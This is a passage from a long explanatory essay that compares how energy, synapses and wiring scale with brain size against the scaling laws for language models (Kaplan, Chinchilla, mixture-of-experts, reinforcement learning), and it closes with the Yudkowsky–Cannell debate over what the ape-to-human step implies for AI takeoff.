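Elephants don't fit the linear rule. At 6 kilocalories a day per billion neurons, the elephant brain's 257 billion neurons would need about 1,500 kilocalories a day. But nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, where neurons use less energy. If the elephant's cerebellar neurons use as much energy as those in the six species, and all its other neurons use as much as cortical neurons, the total is only about 320 kilocalories. This estimate leaves out white matter and some other tissue, and for humans the same method gives about two-thirds of the measured total. Raising the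 elephant estimate by half to allow for this gives 480 kilocalories, less than a third of what the linear rule predicts. The rule therefore applies to brains with the usual mix of neurons, and estimates based on neuron count alone can be badly wrong for others.

### Cost per neuron and cost per gram

Energy use also increases with brain volume, but with a lower exponent. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, collected measurements from eleven mammals and found that the brain's total energy use grows as its volume to the power 0.86. For the cerebral cortex the exponent is 0.85, so a cortex ten times larger uses about seven times the energy. Herculano-Houzel took her metabolic data from this collection, so the two studies aren't independent. They differ mainly on how many neurons a larger brain contains.

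Karbowski estimated from older cell counts that neuron density falls as volume to the power −0.20 to −0.32. If so, the number of neurons grows more slowly than energy use, and each neuron in a larger brain costs more. Herculano-Houzel replied that density doesn't fall at one rate in all mammals. If density falls as mass to the power −*d*, the number of neurons grows as mass to the power 1 − *d*, and

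energy ∝ mass^0.85 ∝ neurons^(0.85/(1 − *d*)).

The two rules agree exactly when *d* is 0.15. The next table applies both rules to a brain ten times heavier, using the density exponents that Herculano-Houzel reports. The last row instead assumes that density stays constant.

| Group | *d* | Growth in neurons, and in energy if each neuron costs the same | Growth in energy if it follows mass^0.85 |
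|---|---|---|---|
| Rodents | 0.367 | 4.3 times | 7.1 times |
| All mammals in her samples | 0.172 | 6.7 times | 7.1 times |
| Primates | 0.123 | 7.5 times | 7.1 times |
| Constant density | 0 | 10 times | 7.1 times |

Across mammals, the two rules make almost the same predictions, which explains how both could fit the data. The predictions differ when neuron density stays constant, which is how Herculano-Houzel often describes primates. A primate brain ten times larger would then have ten times the neurons and use ten times the energy. In her own measurements, though, primate density falls slightly, enough to bring the two predictions close together. The larger conflict is in rodents, where density falls much faster than *d* = 0.15.

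The six-species data slightly favour Karbowski's position for rodents. From mouse to squirrel, the number of neurons grows 6.7 times and glucose use grows 9 times, so glucose use per neuron rises by 36%. From macaque to human, the number of neurons grows 13.5 times and glucose use grows 14.9 times, but the baboon, whose brain size is between theirs, uses the most glucose per neuron of the three. Three species in each group are too few to establish whether glucose use per neuron really rises with brain size in rodents but not in primates.

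If rodent neuron density kept falling at the same rate, a rodent brain with 86 billion neurons would weigh about 31 kilograms. If each neuron used a fixed amount of energy, that brain would use about 500 kilocalories a day, like a human brain. If energy use instead scaled with brain mass to the power 0.85, starting from the mouse, it would use more than 5,000. The largest rodent, the capybara, has only about 1.5 billion neurons. Primates avoid such high energy use under either rule because they fit many more neurons into the same volume.

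### Cheaper neurons in other animals

In the formula energy = *k* × neurons^*b*, the mammal data give a *b* close to 1. The constant *k* is lower in other animals, whose neurons each use much less energy.

*Avian neurons consume three times less glucose than mammalian neurons* (von Eugen, Endepols and colleagues, 2022) reports that an awake pigeon uses about 1.86 × 10^-9 µmol of glucose per neuron per minute, roughly a third of the mammalian average. The measurements were made with PET, a scanning method that follows a radioactive tracer through the body.

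Tighter packing of neurons explains only a little of the gap in energy use per neuron between pigeons and rats. The figures for pigeons imply about 147,000 neurons per milligram, 1.3 times the density in a rat. Most of the saving comes from the tissue's lower energy use. A gram of pigeon brain uses 0.27 µmol of glucose a minute, compared with 0.68 in a rat, even though it contains more neurons. Bird neurons are also small, and a smaller cell should need less energy, but Onur Güntürkün, who led the research group, said in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Clever birds have cheap neurons* (2022) that size alone couldn't explain such a large difference. He suggested that birds' higher body temperature might contribute, along with factors that nobody has identified.

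The study was small, with four awake pigeons and six under anaesthetic. It took its neuron densities from a separate 2016 paper, according to Scientific American, so an error in those counts would carry over into the estimate of glucose use per neuron. The error would have to be threefold to remove the difference, though, and the low glucose use per gram doesn't depend on neuron counts.

Cold-blooded animals also use less energy on brain tissue, by rough estimates about a quarter as much as warm-blooded animals, partly because chemical reactions run more slowly at lower temperatures. Pigeon neurons also use less energy than mammalian neurons, which is more surprising because pigeons are warmer than most mammals.

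A fixed energy budget per neuron is therefore a regularity among the mammals measured so far. It isn't the minimum a neuron needs, because pigeon neurons run on a third as much. It's less clear whether a pigeon neuron does as much useful work as a mammalian one, although von Eugen and colleagues think the lower energy use doesn't compromise signalling.

### Whether blood supply sets the budget

Neurons in mice and humans use similar amounts of energy, even though they differ in size and number of connections. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman argue that supply determines how much energy neurons use, which is about as much as the capillaries, the finest blood vessels, can deliver. The more usual explanation is that blood vessels adjust, both within seconds and over evolution, to provide the fuel active neurons need.

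The brain extracts only about 40% of the oxygen that arrives in its blood. Herculano-Houzel and Rothman found an average close to 40% in seven mammals whose brains differ almost a thousandfold in mass. The conventional explanation is that the other 60% is a safety margin.

Their reply depends on how oxygen leaves the blood. It diffuses from capillaries into the tissue at a rate set by the total length of the capillaries and the difference in oxygen pressure between blood and tissue. The brain can't quickly increase the length because blood already flows through all its capillaries, and oxygen pressure in the tissue stays nearly constant. Faster blood flow raises the average oxygen pressure in the capillaries, but never above that in the arteries, so each further increase in flow delivers less extra oxygen. In their model, doubling the blood flow to a region raises its oxygen use by at most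 about 40%.

Measurements fit this well. When people or rats look at a bright, changing image, blood flow to the visual cortex rises by more than twice the percentage that oxygen use does, and the share of oxygen extracted drops below 30%. The model accounts for about 85% of the variation in blood flow in the data. Exercising muscle, by contrast, opens more capillaries and extracts up to 95% of the oxygen that reaches it.

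This is good evidence that an existing brain can raise its energy use only so far from one minute to the next, but weaker evidence that supply determines how much energy neurons use across species. Capillaries take up only about 1 to 4% of brain tissue, so it seems that evolution could add more, and Herculano-Houzel and Rothman leave open what sets their density. *Resting Rates of Blood Flow and Glucose Use per Neuron* found that regions of the rat brain with more blood-vessel cells per neuron also use more glucose per neuron. Supply could cause this pattern, but it would also appear if the brain grew more vessels wherever neurons were most active.

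The supply account is also in tension with the linear rule. In rodents, capillary density doesn't consistently follow neuron density across brain regions. If capillaries set the energy budget, neurons in crowded regions must each get less energy. The similar averages across species would then be weak evidence of what an individual neuron needs, and something else would have to explain why supply per neuron is about the same in a mouse and a human.

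### Synapses

Synapses correspond more closely to a network's parameters than neurons do, and their number doesn't have to grow in step with the number of neurons. Sherwood and colleagues counted both in the visual areas of primate brains for *Invariant Synapse Density and Neuronal Connectivity Scaling in Primate Neocortical Evolution* (2020). They found that synapse density varied only 1.9-fold across species and didn't depend significantly on brain mass, while neurons were sparser in larger brains. Neurons in larger brains therefore have more synapses each. Humans had the most synapses per neuron, though generally no more than their brain size would predict.

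Macaque neurons, however, receive fewer synapses than similar mouse neurons, even though the macaque brain is about 200 times heavier. *Primate neuronal connections are sparse in cortex as compared to mouse* (Wildenberg et al., 2021) used electron microscopy to reconstruct 15,748 synapses in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes, and found two to five times fewer synapses per neuron in macaques.

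These results can both be right, because Sherwood and colleagues compared primates with one another, while Wildenberg and colleagues compared one primate with one rodent. The brain region may also matter. *Pyramidal cells in V1 of African rodents are bigger, more branched and more spiny than those in primates* reports that neurons in the primary visual cortex get larger and spinier as brain size increases in rodents, but stay much the same in primates. In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, primate neurons do get larger and spinier with brain size. Comparing a macaque neuron from that region with a mouse neuron might have given quite a different result, so the two-to-fivefold gap shouldn't be applied to the whole cortex.

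Wildenberg and colleagues also tested a possible cause by training artificial networks of different sizes on cognitive tasks, with a penalty either for making and keeping connections or for activity. With the penalty on connections, larger networks ended up with fewer connections per unit, as in the macaque. Such a penalty is therefore enough to produce the pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that this is why macaques have it.

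Energy use per synapse falls as brains grow. If synapse density is constant, the number of synapses grows in proportion to brain volume, while energy use grows as volume to the power 0.85. Energy per synapse is then proportional to volume to the power −0.15, so it falls by about 30% when volume increases tenfold. Karbowski attributes this to neurons in larger brains firing less often, or to their synapses failing more often to pass a signal on. Either would leave a larger share of synapses idle at any moment.

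The later paper *Approximate Invariance of Metabolic Energy per Synapse during Development in Mammalian Brains*, also by Karbowski, estimates that synapses in macaque and human cortex may use a fifth or a sixth as much glucose as those in rats and cats. The −0.15 rule predicts only about a 2.7-fold difference between rats and humans. The remaining factor of two probably reflects differences in the synapse counts used in the estimate, so synapse density is only approximately constant across mammals.

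A dense artificial network doesn't make the saving that larger brains do, because its operations per parameter don't fall as it grows. The nearest equivalent is a mixture-of-experts design.

### Wiring

The grey matter of the cerebral cortex contains neurons' cell bodies, their dendrites and most of their synapses. The white matter beneath it consists mainly of axons, the long output fibres of neurons, which connect distant parts of the cortex. Zhang and Sejnowski (2000), in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter of cerebral cortex*, found that white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. White matter scales as grey matter to the power of 1.23 in mammals from the pygmy shrew to the elephant, according to a summary in the blog post *paper a day* (2006). At that exponent, ten times the grey matter comes with about 17 times the white matter.

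Geometry can account for an exponent of this size. Suppose that every patch of cortical surface sends out the same thickness of fibre bundle, whatever the size of the brain, and that the fibres lengthen in proportion to the brain's width. Width grows as volume to the power 1/3. If the cortex also thickens slightly as it grows, as volume to the power 0.1, its surface grows as volume to the power 0.9. Multiplying bundle area by length gives

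white matter ∝ grey matter^(0.9 + 0.33) = grey matter^1.23.

Most later work supports the finding that white matter grows faster than gray matter as brains get larger, but not a single law for all mammals. *Frontal White Matter Volume Is Associated with Brain Enlargement and Higher Structural Connectivity in Anthropoid Primates* gives an exponent of 1.18 for 18 species of monkeys and apes, including humans, with a confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.30. It corrects for shared ancestry because closely related species aren't independent evidence. *White Matter Volume and White/Gray Matter Ratio in Mammalian Species* compared several groups of mammals and found no universal relation between white and gray matter volume.

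Rodents and primates differ even more in how the volume of the cortex scales with its number of neurons. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification across rodent and primate brains* reports that total cortical volume, including white matter, grows as the number of cortical neurons to the power 1.65 in rodents and 0.97 in primates. Ten times as many cortical neurons would need about 45 times the volume in a rodent but only about 9 times in a primate.

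Both exponents are below 2, the value that would apply if every neuron connected directly to every other. In that case, ten times the neurons would need a hundred times the connections. Larger brains avoid this by connecting selectively. *The meso-connectomes of mouse, marmoset, and macaque*, a 2024 review, describes nearly all-to-all connections between areas of the mouse cortex and a more modular arrangement in primates. The mouse's primary visual cortex connects with all other cortical areas, while in primates it connects almost exclusively with other visual areas.

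White matter also uses only about a third as much energy per unit of volume as grey matter, according to Karbowski, probably because a fatty sheath around most of its fibres reduces the leakage of charged particles, which the cell must pump back. Its energy use per unit of volume also falls faster than grey matter's as brains get larger, with an exponent of about −0.25. If white matter volume grows with an exponent of 1.23, its total energy use grows with an exponent of about 0.98. This result is approximate because the exponents come from different samples of mammals, but it suggests that the disproportionate growth in wiring puts more strain on a brain's space than on its energy supply.

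Signals also take longer to cross a larger brain. In a brain with ten times the volume, fibres are about 2.2 times as long if they lengthen in proportion to the brain's width. Signal speed in sheathed fibres is roughly proportional to their thickness, but limited data that Karbowski cites suggest that fibres connecting the two halves of the brain thicken by only about 17%. A signal would therefore take nearly twice as long to cross. Large computing clusters also lose efficiency to communication, but their engineers can change the network links between chips without redesigning the chips.

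Linear scaling therefore describes some of the brain's resource needs better than others. In mammals with ordinary proportions, energy use is close to linear in the number of neurons, with a spread of about 40% between species. It grows more slowly than the number of synapses. The volume of long-range wiring grows faster than grey matter, but its exponent of about 1.2 is too small to create an abrupt limit. A thousandfold increase in grey matter would need about 5,000 times the white matter, five times what a linear rule gives.

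### Food, birth and heat

Brains nevertheless stopped growing at a few kilograms. A likely reason is that an animal has to fuel its brain from a small and unreliable energy supply. The brain uses about 8% of the body's energy in mice, 13% in monkeys and 20 to 25% in humans, according to Herculano-Houzel and Rothman.

The brain's share of an animal's energy use tends to rise as animals get bigger, even if brain and body grow in proportion. Whole-body energy use grows roughly as body mass to the power 0.75, so an animal ten times heavier uses about 5.6 times the energy. Under Karbowski's exponent of 0.86, a brain ten times heavier uses about 7.2 times the energy, which raises its share by 29%. In a primate whose neuron density stayed constant, the brain would use ten times the energy and its share would rise by 78%.

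Herculano-Houzel uses orangutans to show how little energy an ape can have to spare. They feed for four to five hours a day and still lose weight in months when fruit is scarce. In those months, females take in at most about 1,800 kilocalories a day, of which the brain needs an estimated 180. A human ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would have needed another 180 kilocalories a day to support twice as many neurons, even when it already had too little to eat.

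Karina Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel developed this argument in 2012 by calculating that limited feeding hours and the low energy yield of raw food force a trade-off between a large body and a large number of neurons. This would explain why gorillas outweigh humans but have much smaller brains. Herculano-Houzel proposes that human ancestors escaped the trade-off by cooking, which makes food faster to eat and releases more of its energy. The energy requirements in this argument are better established than the role of cooking, since better hunting, food sharing or a smaller gut could also have helped human ancestors feed a larger brain.

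Birth also limits brain size, because a baby's head has to pass through the mother's pelvis. A human newborn's brain is less than a third of its adult size, so most of its growth happens after birth, over years in which the child depends on others for food.

Heat seems to be less of an obstacle. Nearly all the energy a brain uses ends up as heat, and larger brains have less surface for their volume. A human brain would produce about five times as much heat per square centimetre of outer surface as a mouse brain of the same shape. But blood carries most of the heat away, and blood flow rises in proportion to energy use. A litre of arterial blood holds about 200 millilitres of oxygen, and using 40% of it releases roughly 1,600 joules, enough to warm the blood by about 0.4°C. Mouse and human brains extract a similar share of the oxygen, so the blood should warm by about the same amount in both.

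None of these limits comes from a steep scaling exponent. A brain with twice the neurons would need only about twice the energy, but an animal might not be able to find that much food or give birth to a head that large. Data centres are also limited by power and cooling, but at a far larger scale, and their owners can spend money to raise those limits. So the size at which brains stopped growing is poor evidence of how large artificial networks can get.

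## Studies of size and performance: what extra size buys

A network or brain ten times larger takes roughly ten times the resources to run, but it could perform ten times better, slightly better or no better. Researchers can measure the effect of size in artificial networks by training many that differ only in size or in the amount of training text. Nobody can do this with brains, so the evidence from animals and people comes from comparisons in which many other things also differ.

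### The scaling-law experiments

Researchers usually measure how well a language model predicts text by its loss. At each position in a text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%, for the correct token.

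Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They also varied the networks' shape, for example by using more but narrower layers. At a fixed number of parameters, shape changed the loss by only a few percent across a wide range of shapes, while size mattered much more. With enough text and training time, loss was proportional to *N*^−0.076, where *N* is the number of parameters. Doubling *N* therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95, and at that rate a tenfold increase would multiply it by 0.84.

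Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should use extra computation mainly to make networks larger. For ten times the computation, they recommended a network 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which reports the DeepMind experiments behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, overturned this advice. The researchers trained more than 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, each on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

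One difference between the two studies was the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the parameter updates as training goes on. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run, regardless of length. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, which gave a lower final loss. They think the fixed schedule helped produce the earlier advice to favour model size.

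They estimated the best balance between size and text in three ways. First, they picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of computation. Second, they fixed the computation at nine levels and varied the size of the network, which showed a best size at each level. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens, *D*. All three methods implied that parameters and training tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. The first method gives 205 billion tokens for a network with 10 billion parameters and 21.2 trillion for one with a trillion, or about 20 tokens per parameter in both cases.

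The published constants for the formula were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of 240 runs from a graph and noticed that the original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted the other two methods. The fitting program had stopped too early, as the original team later confirmed. The corrected version is

loss = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2,085/*D*^0.366

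and it agrees with the rule of 20. The rule comes from a trade-off. Training computation is proportional to *N* × *D*, so with a fixed budget, a network that is 1% larger has to train on about 1% less text. At the best balance, the gain from the extra parameters exactly offsets the loss from the missing text. Because the two exponents are so similar, this happens where the two penalties are about equal. With 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, they are 0.160 and 0.153.

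### What a tenfold larger network gains

A tenfold increase in *N* divides the size penalty by 10^0.348, or about 2.2. How much this lowers the total loss depends on the other two terms. The next table applies the corrected formula to a larger network with the same text, then to networks that also get more text.

| Parameters | Tokens | Size penalty | Text penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
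| 10 billion | 20 billion | 0.160 | 0.356 | 2.33 |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 0.032 | 0.028 | 1.88 |

Making a billion-parameter network ten times larger lowers its loss by 8% if it trains on the same 20 billion tokens of text. Even an infinitely large network could only reach a loss of 2.17 on that much text. If the text also grows tenfold, which takes 100 times the training computation, the loss falls by 16%. The next two 100-fold increases in computation lower it by 8% and then 4%. Each 100-fold increase divides the part of the loss above *E* by about 2.3, so halving that part takes about 50 times the computation.

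The last two rows extrapolate well beyond the networks in the experiments, and the formula isn't very reliable that far out. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap in computation widened between the runs used to fit it and the runs it predicted. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula in which the effects of size and text interact. On one large set of runs, its error in predicting larger networks was about a third of the original formula's, though it was hardly any better on the most distant predictions. Forecasts for much larger networks also assume that loss will keep following a power law, and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), there is no settled explanation of why it does.

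### From loss to ability

A 1% fall in loss can come with a much larger gain in ability. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a network with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much computation as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

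Hoffmann and colleagues also used a better optimizer, which may explain some of this gain. Chinchilla still did worse than Gopher in four of the 57 subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic.

Loss can hide large changes in ability because it is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with any particular skill. Suppose ten tokens in a thousand-token text depend on arithmetic, and a better model raises the probability of each from 10% to 90%. The loss on the text falls by only 0.022, or about 1% if it started at 2, although the model now usually succeeds at arithmetic where it used to fail. If the same fall were spread evenly over all thousand tokens, the probability of each correct token would rise by a factor of only 1.02, and a user would probably notice nothing.

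Small improvements in accuracy per step can produce large improvements on tasks with many steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, completes a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% accuracy per step it completes the task 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 95% of the time. Beyond that point, further reductions in loss can raise the completion rate on this task by at most 5 percentage points.

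Researchers can avoid part of this problem by fitting curves directly to test results. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) does this for the share of problems that models solve. The most stable fits used the probability that a model gave to a known correct solution. Their estimates stabilized even when they were based on models that used about five orders of magnitude less compute than the model being predicted. Progress on a particular test can therefore be fairly predictable, but predicting it requires data on that test.

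### Mixture-of-experts and over-trained networks

The formula treats size as a single number, which doesn't work for mixture-of-experts networks. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained networks with different shares of inactive experts and found that those with a larger share reached a lower loss for the same training computation. The best sparser networks had more parameters in total but fewer active ones, so the same computation covered more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* reports the same pattern at five levels of computation.

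If memory caps total parameters, making a network sparser helps only up to a point. Abnar and colleagues also found that when a sparse and a dense network had the same loss, the sparse one tended to do worse at reading comprehension. They suspect that the sparse network does too little computation per token. Writing out intermediate reasoning helped sparse networks more than dense ones with a similar number of active parameters, which fits this explanation. So does Li's finding that knowledge of obscure facts depends more on total parameters than on active ones. It seems that stored parameters help mostly with knowledge, while some kinds of reasoning also need more computation per token.

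A sparser design could lower the loss at every size or make it fall faster as networks grow. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) works out when extra experts mainly lower the loss at every size, by changing the formula's constants but not its exponents. In that case, a tenfold increase in size still divides the size penalty by the same factor as before.

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, so developers who expect a model to be heavily used often train it on more tokens. Google trained Gemma-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens, according to *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026). That is about 860 tokens per parameter. For a network of this size trained on this much data, the corrected formula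 gives a loss of 2.04. Under the rule of 20, the same training computation would produce a network with 46 billion parameters and a loss of 2.00. The smaller network's loss is about 2% higher, but it needs less than a sixth as much computation per token to run. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* finds a further advantage when a model makes several attempts at each problem, because a smaller model can make more attempts within the same total budget.

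### Reinforcement learning and computation at run time

Developers now put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, a stage of training that comes after a model has learned to predict text. The model tries to solve problems, and an algorithm adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) tracked the share of unseen problems that models solved during this stage. It rose along an S-shaped curve:

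pass rate = *P*₀ + (*P*max − *P*₀) / (1 + (*C*half/*C*)^*s*)

Here *C* is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, *P*₀ is the starting pass rate, *P*max is the ceiling, *C*half is the computation needed for half of the possible gain, and *s* sets the steepness of the curve. With *s* equal to 1, a model that starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 70% would reach 24.5% at a tenth of *C*half, 45% at *C*half, 65.5% at ten times *C*half and 69.5% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases each add about 20 percentage points, and the third adds only 4.

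Most training runs stop well before the curve flattens, according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). In that range, a simpler rule also works, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points. Both rules fitted the existing data almost perfectly. They predicted maths results reliably up to twice the computation, but were less accurate for coding and planning. A doubling is small compared with the tenfold steps in the loss formula, so these fits are weak evidence about where the ceiling lies for a much larger run.

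A model can also do better without any change to its parameters by using more computation on each problem. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of fifty succeeds 99.5% of the time. Repeated attempts help only if the right answer can be recognised, for example by a program that checks proofs. Real attempts also tend to share mistakes, so the gains are usually smaller than this calculation suggests.

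The table of losses covers only larger networks and more text, so it understates what developers can get from more computation. Reinforcement learning or longer reasoning may help more when a larger network or more text adds little.

### Brain size and performance across species

No single measure of ability applies to every species, so comparisons between animals have nothing like the loss formula. In the widest test so far, *The evolution of self-control* (2014), MacLean and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species. *The comparative science of "self-control"* describes both tasks. In one, an animal got used to finding food in one place and then watched it being moved to another. Searching in the old place counted as an error. In the other, the animal learned to reach into the open end of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent one without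 grabbing straight at the food and hitting the wall.

Absolute brain volume predicted the scores best, considerably better than brain volume adjusted for body mass. You would expect this if performance depended on the total amount of brain tissue. But the pattern comes mainly from monkeys and apes. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds* reports that the correlation with brain size was statistically significant among them (*p* < 0.01) but not among the other mammals (*p* = 0.71). Monkeys and apes were also the only group to do better than chance in the first task. However, some of the other groups in that comparison were tiny (three species of bird and one rodent), so the test could easily have missed a real effect in them.

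The tasks measure a narrow skill. The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a movement, whereas self-control often means giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* makes this distinction and found that the three birds did about as well as great apes. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that absolute brain size predicted performance among the birds, even though they matched primates with much larger brains. A small songbird also did well on the cylinder task in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*.

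Dense packing of neurons explains some of this. Olkowicz and colleagues counted neurons in 28 bird species in 2016 and found that parrots and songbirds have far more neurons per gram of brain than most mammals. Large parrots and crows have as many forebrain neurons as some monkeys with much larger brains, so brain volume is a poor measure of size when comparing birds with mammals. But ravens still have several times fewer forebrain neurons than great apes, so neuron count doesn't fully explain their equal scores. The test may be too easy to separate the best performers.

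Elephants make it even harder to choose a measure. They have heavier brains than humans and more neurons in total, but far fewer neurons in the cortex. The cortex plausibly matters most for reasoning. But if researchers prefer cortical neuron count because humans rank first on it, the ranking is no longer evidence that the measure is right.

*Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a review, calls the link between brain size and cognitive ability highly controversial. It lists several positive results, but they involve different measures of brain size. Among 39 species of carnivore, brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving a problem, while absolute volume mattered in MacLean and colleagues' primates. Larger-brained dog breeds were better at holding back an action. Comparing breeds avoids differences between species, but breeders have also selected dogs for temperament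 and trainability. The studies suggest that larger brains often help in closely related animals, but they can't show how much ability a tenfold increase would bring.

### Brain volume and test scores in humans

Studies of people avoid the differences between species and can use much larger samples. Nave and colleagues (2019) compared brain volume with scores on a short reasoning test in 13,608 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health study. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports their correlation as 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

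A correlation of 0.19 is weak. Less than 4% of the variation in scores is associated with brain volume (0.19 squared is about 0.036). If both measures follow a bell curve, then of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain will have the higher score about 56% of the time.

The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger, because the short test was not very reliable and random errors in scores lower a correlation. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a larger UK Biobank sample of 18,426 people. It also describes a meta-analysis of earlier studies, with more than 8,000 people, that found 0.24, or 0.39 when restricted to healthy adults and better tests. An older meta-analysis of about 1,500 people found 0.33, according to *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, which adds that the literature seems to have overestimated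 the link. Even a correlation of 0.39 leaves about 85% of the variation unexplained.

The correlation also doesn't establish that a larger brain causes higher scores, since good nutrition in childhood could increase both. Men have larger brains than women on average, with little or no difference in average intelligence, so other features of the brain can make up for smaller volume. People's brains differ in size by much less than a factor of ten, so these studies can't show what a far larger brain would do.

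### The step from ape to human

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and humans are much more capable. People debating AI takeoff have used this difference as evidence about the returns to brain size and design. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, infers that both returns were significant but attributes most of the gap in ability to better algorithms. He argues that if quadrupling the size of an ape's brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, evolution would probably have produced it much sooner, since natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly.

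Yudkowsky's argument for returns to brain size relies on energy. Natural selection should push a species towards a balance where an extra unit of energy brings the same reproductive benefit whether it goes to the brain or to another part of the body, such as the immune system. Suppose a mutation then allows the brain to do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking were of little use, or extra neurons added little thinking, the brain should shrink and free energy for the rest of the body. The brains of human ancestors grew instead, so additional brain tissue must have brought more reproductive benefit than using the same energy elsewhere in the body. Yudkowsky concedes that this reveals "very little quantitatively" about how large the returns were.

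This argument would be weaker if cooking made more energy available, as Herculano-Houzel proposes. Each neuron would then have been easier to support, so brains could have grown even without better algorithms and even with falling returns. The reproductive benefit of a larger brain may also overstate how much it improved thinking. Yudkowsky himself mentions that competition for mates can reward individuals only slightly cleverer than their rivals.

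He also argues from the pace of evolution. Brain size in the fossil record seems to have risen steadily or at an increasing rate, with no sign that later improvements were harder to find. Population genetics partly supports this argument. A mutation that raises reproductive success by 3% has only about a 6% chance of spreading through a population, and would need about 875 generations to spread among half a million individuals, so brain evolution would have almost stopped if the benefit of each improvement had fallen close to zero. More intense selection for intelligence could still have hidden a moderate decline in returns, by keeping brains growing even as each improvement in thinking became smaller.

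Cannell gives a different explanation in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He sees the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain that gets about ten times as much training computation. He attributes a factor of three to its size, another three to a longer childhood and a little to adjustments to its design. In his view, this was enough for language, which let people share thoughts and build on what others had learned. He considers that a one-time transition, so he doesn't expect another tenfold increase to bring a comparable leap.

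Anatomy is consistent with the idea that human brains are scaled-up primate brains. Human neurons use about as much energy as those of other primates, and Sherwood and colleagues found that humans have about as many synapses per neuron as their brain size would predict. Yudkowsky agrees that human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains. But these measurements would not reveal a change in how neurons connect or learn, so they don't rule out better algorithms in humans.

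The scaling experiments don't settle the question either. If brains followed the corrected loss formula, tripling both size and experience would reduce the part of the loss above *E* by only about a third. But nobody has shown that brains follow this formula, and such a reduction could mean a small or a large gain in ability.

Culture makes the gap between humans and chimpanzees especially hard to interpret. People had brains of about modern size long before farming or writing, so brain growth can't explain the difference between early hunter-gatherers and the people who landed on the Moon. Knowledge built up over generations explains much of that difference. If it also explains most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees, the returns to a larger individual brain could be fairly small. Yudkowsky replies that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra even if they could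 transfer skills directly from one brain to another. If so, shared knowledge and a better brain depend on each other, and there's no clear way to determine how much each contributes.

Cannell argues that language was a one-time gain because nothing is more general than a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. This is the weakest part of his argument. Yudkowsky had already objected that a person could in principle follow a universal computer's steps on paper without understanding what it was calculating. Generality in this sense doesn't limit how quickly or how well a mind understands things. The objection allows for minds far better than ours, but it isn't evidence that a larger brain would be enough to produce one.

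The main difficulty for both is that this happened in only one lineage. Brain size, language, childhood, diet and social life all changed over the same few million years, and there is no other case where just one of these changed. The history does rule out the claim that human intelligence required a brain a hundred times the size of an ape's, because about four times was enough in combination with the other changes. We don't know how much of the improvement came from size alone, or whether another fourfold increase would bring as much.

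## Estimates and measurements: computation, memory and energy in brains and machines

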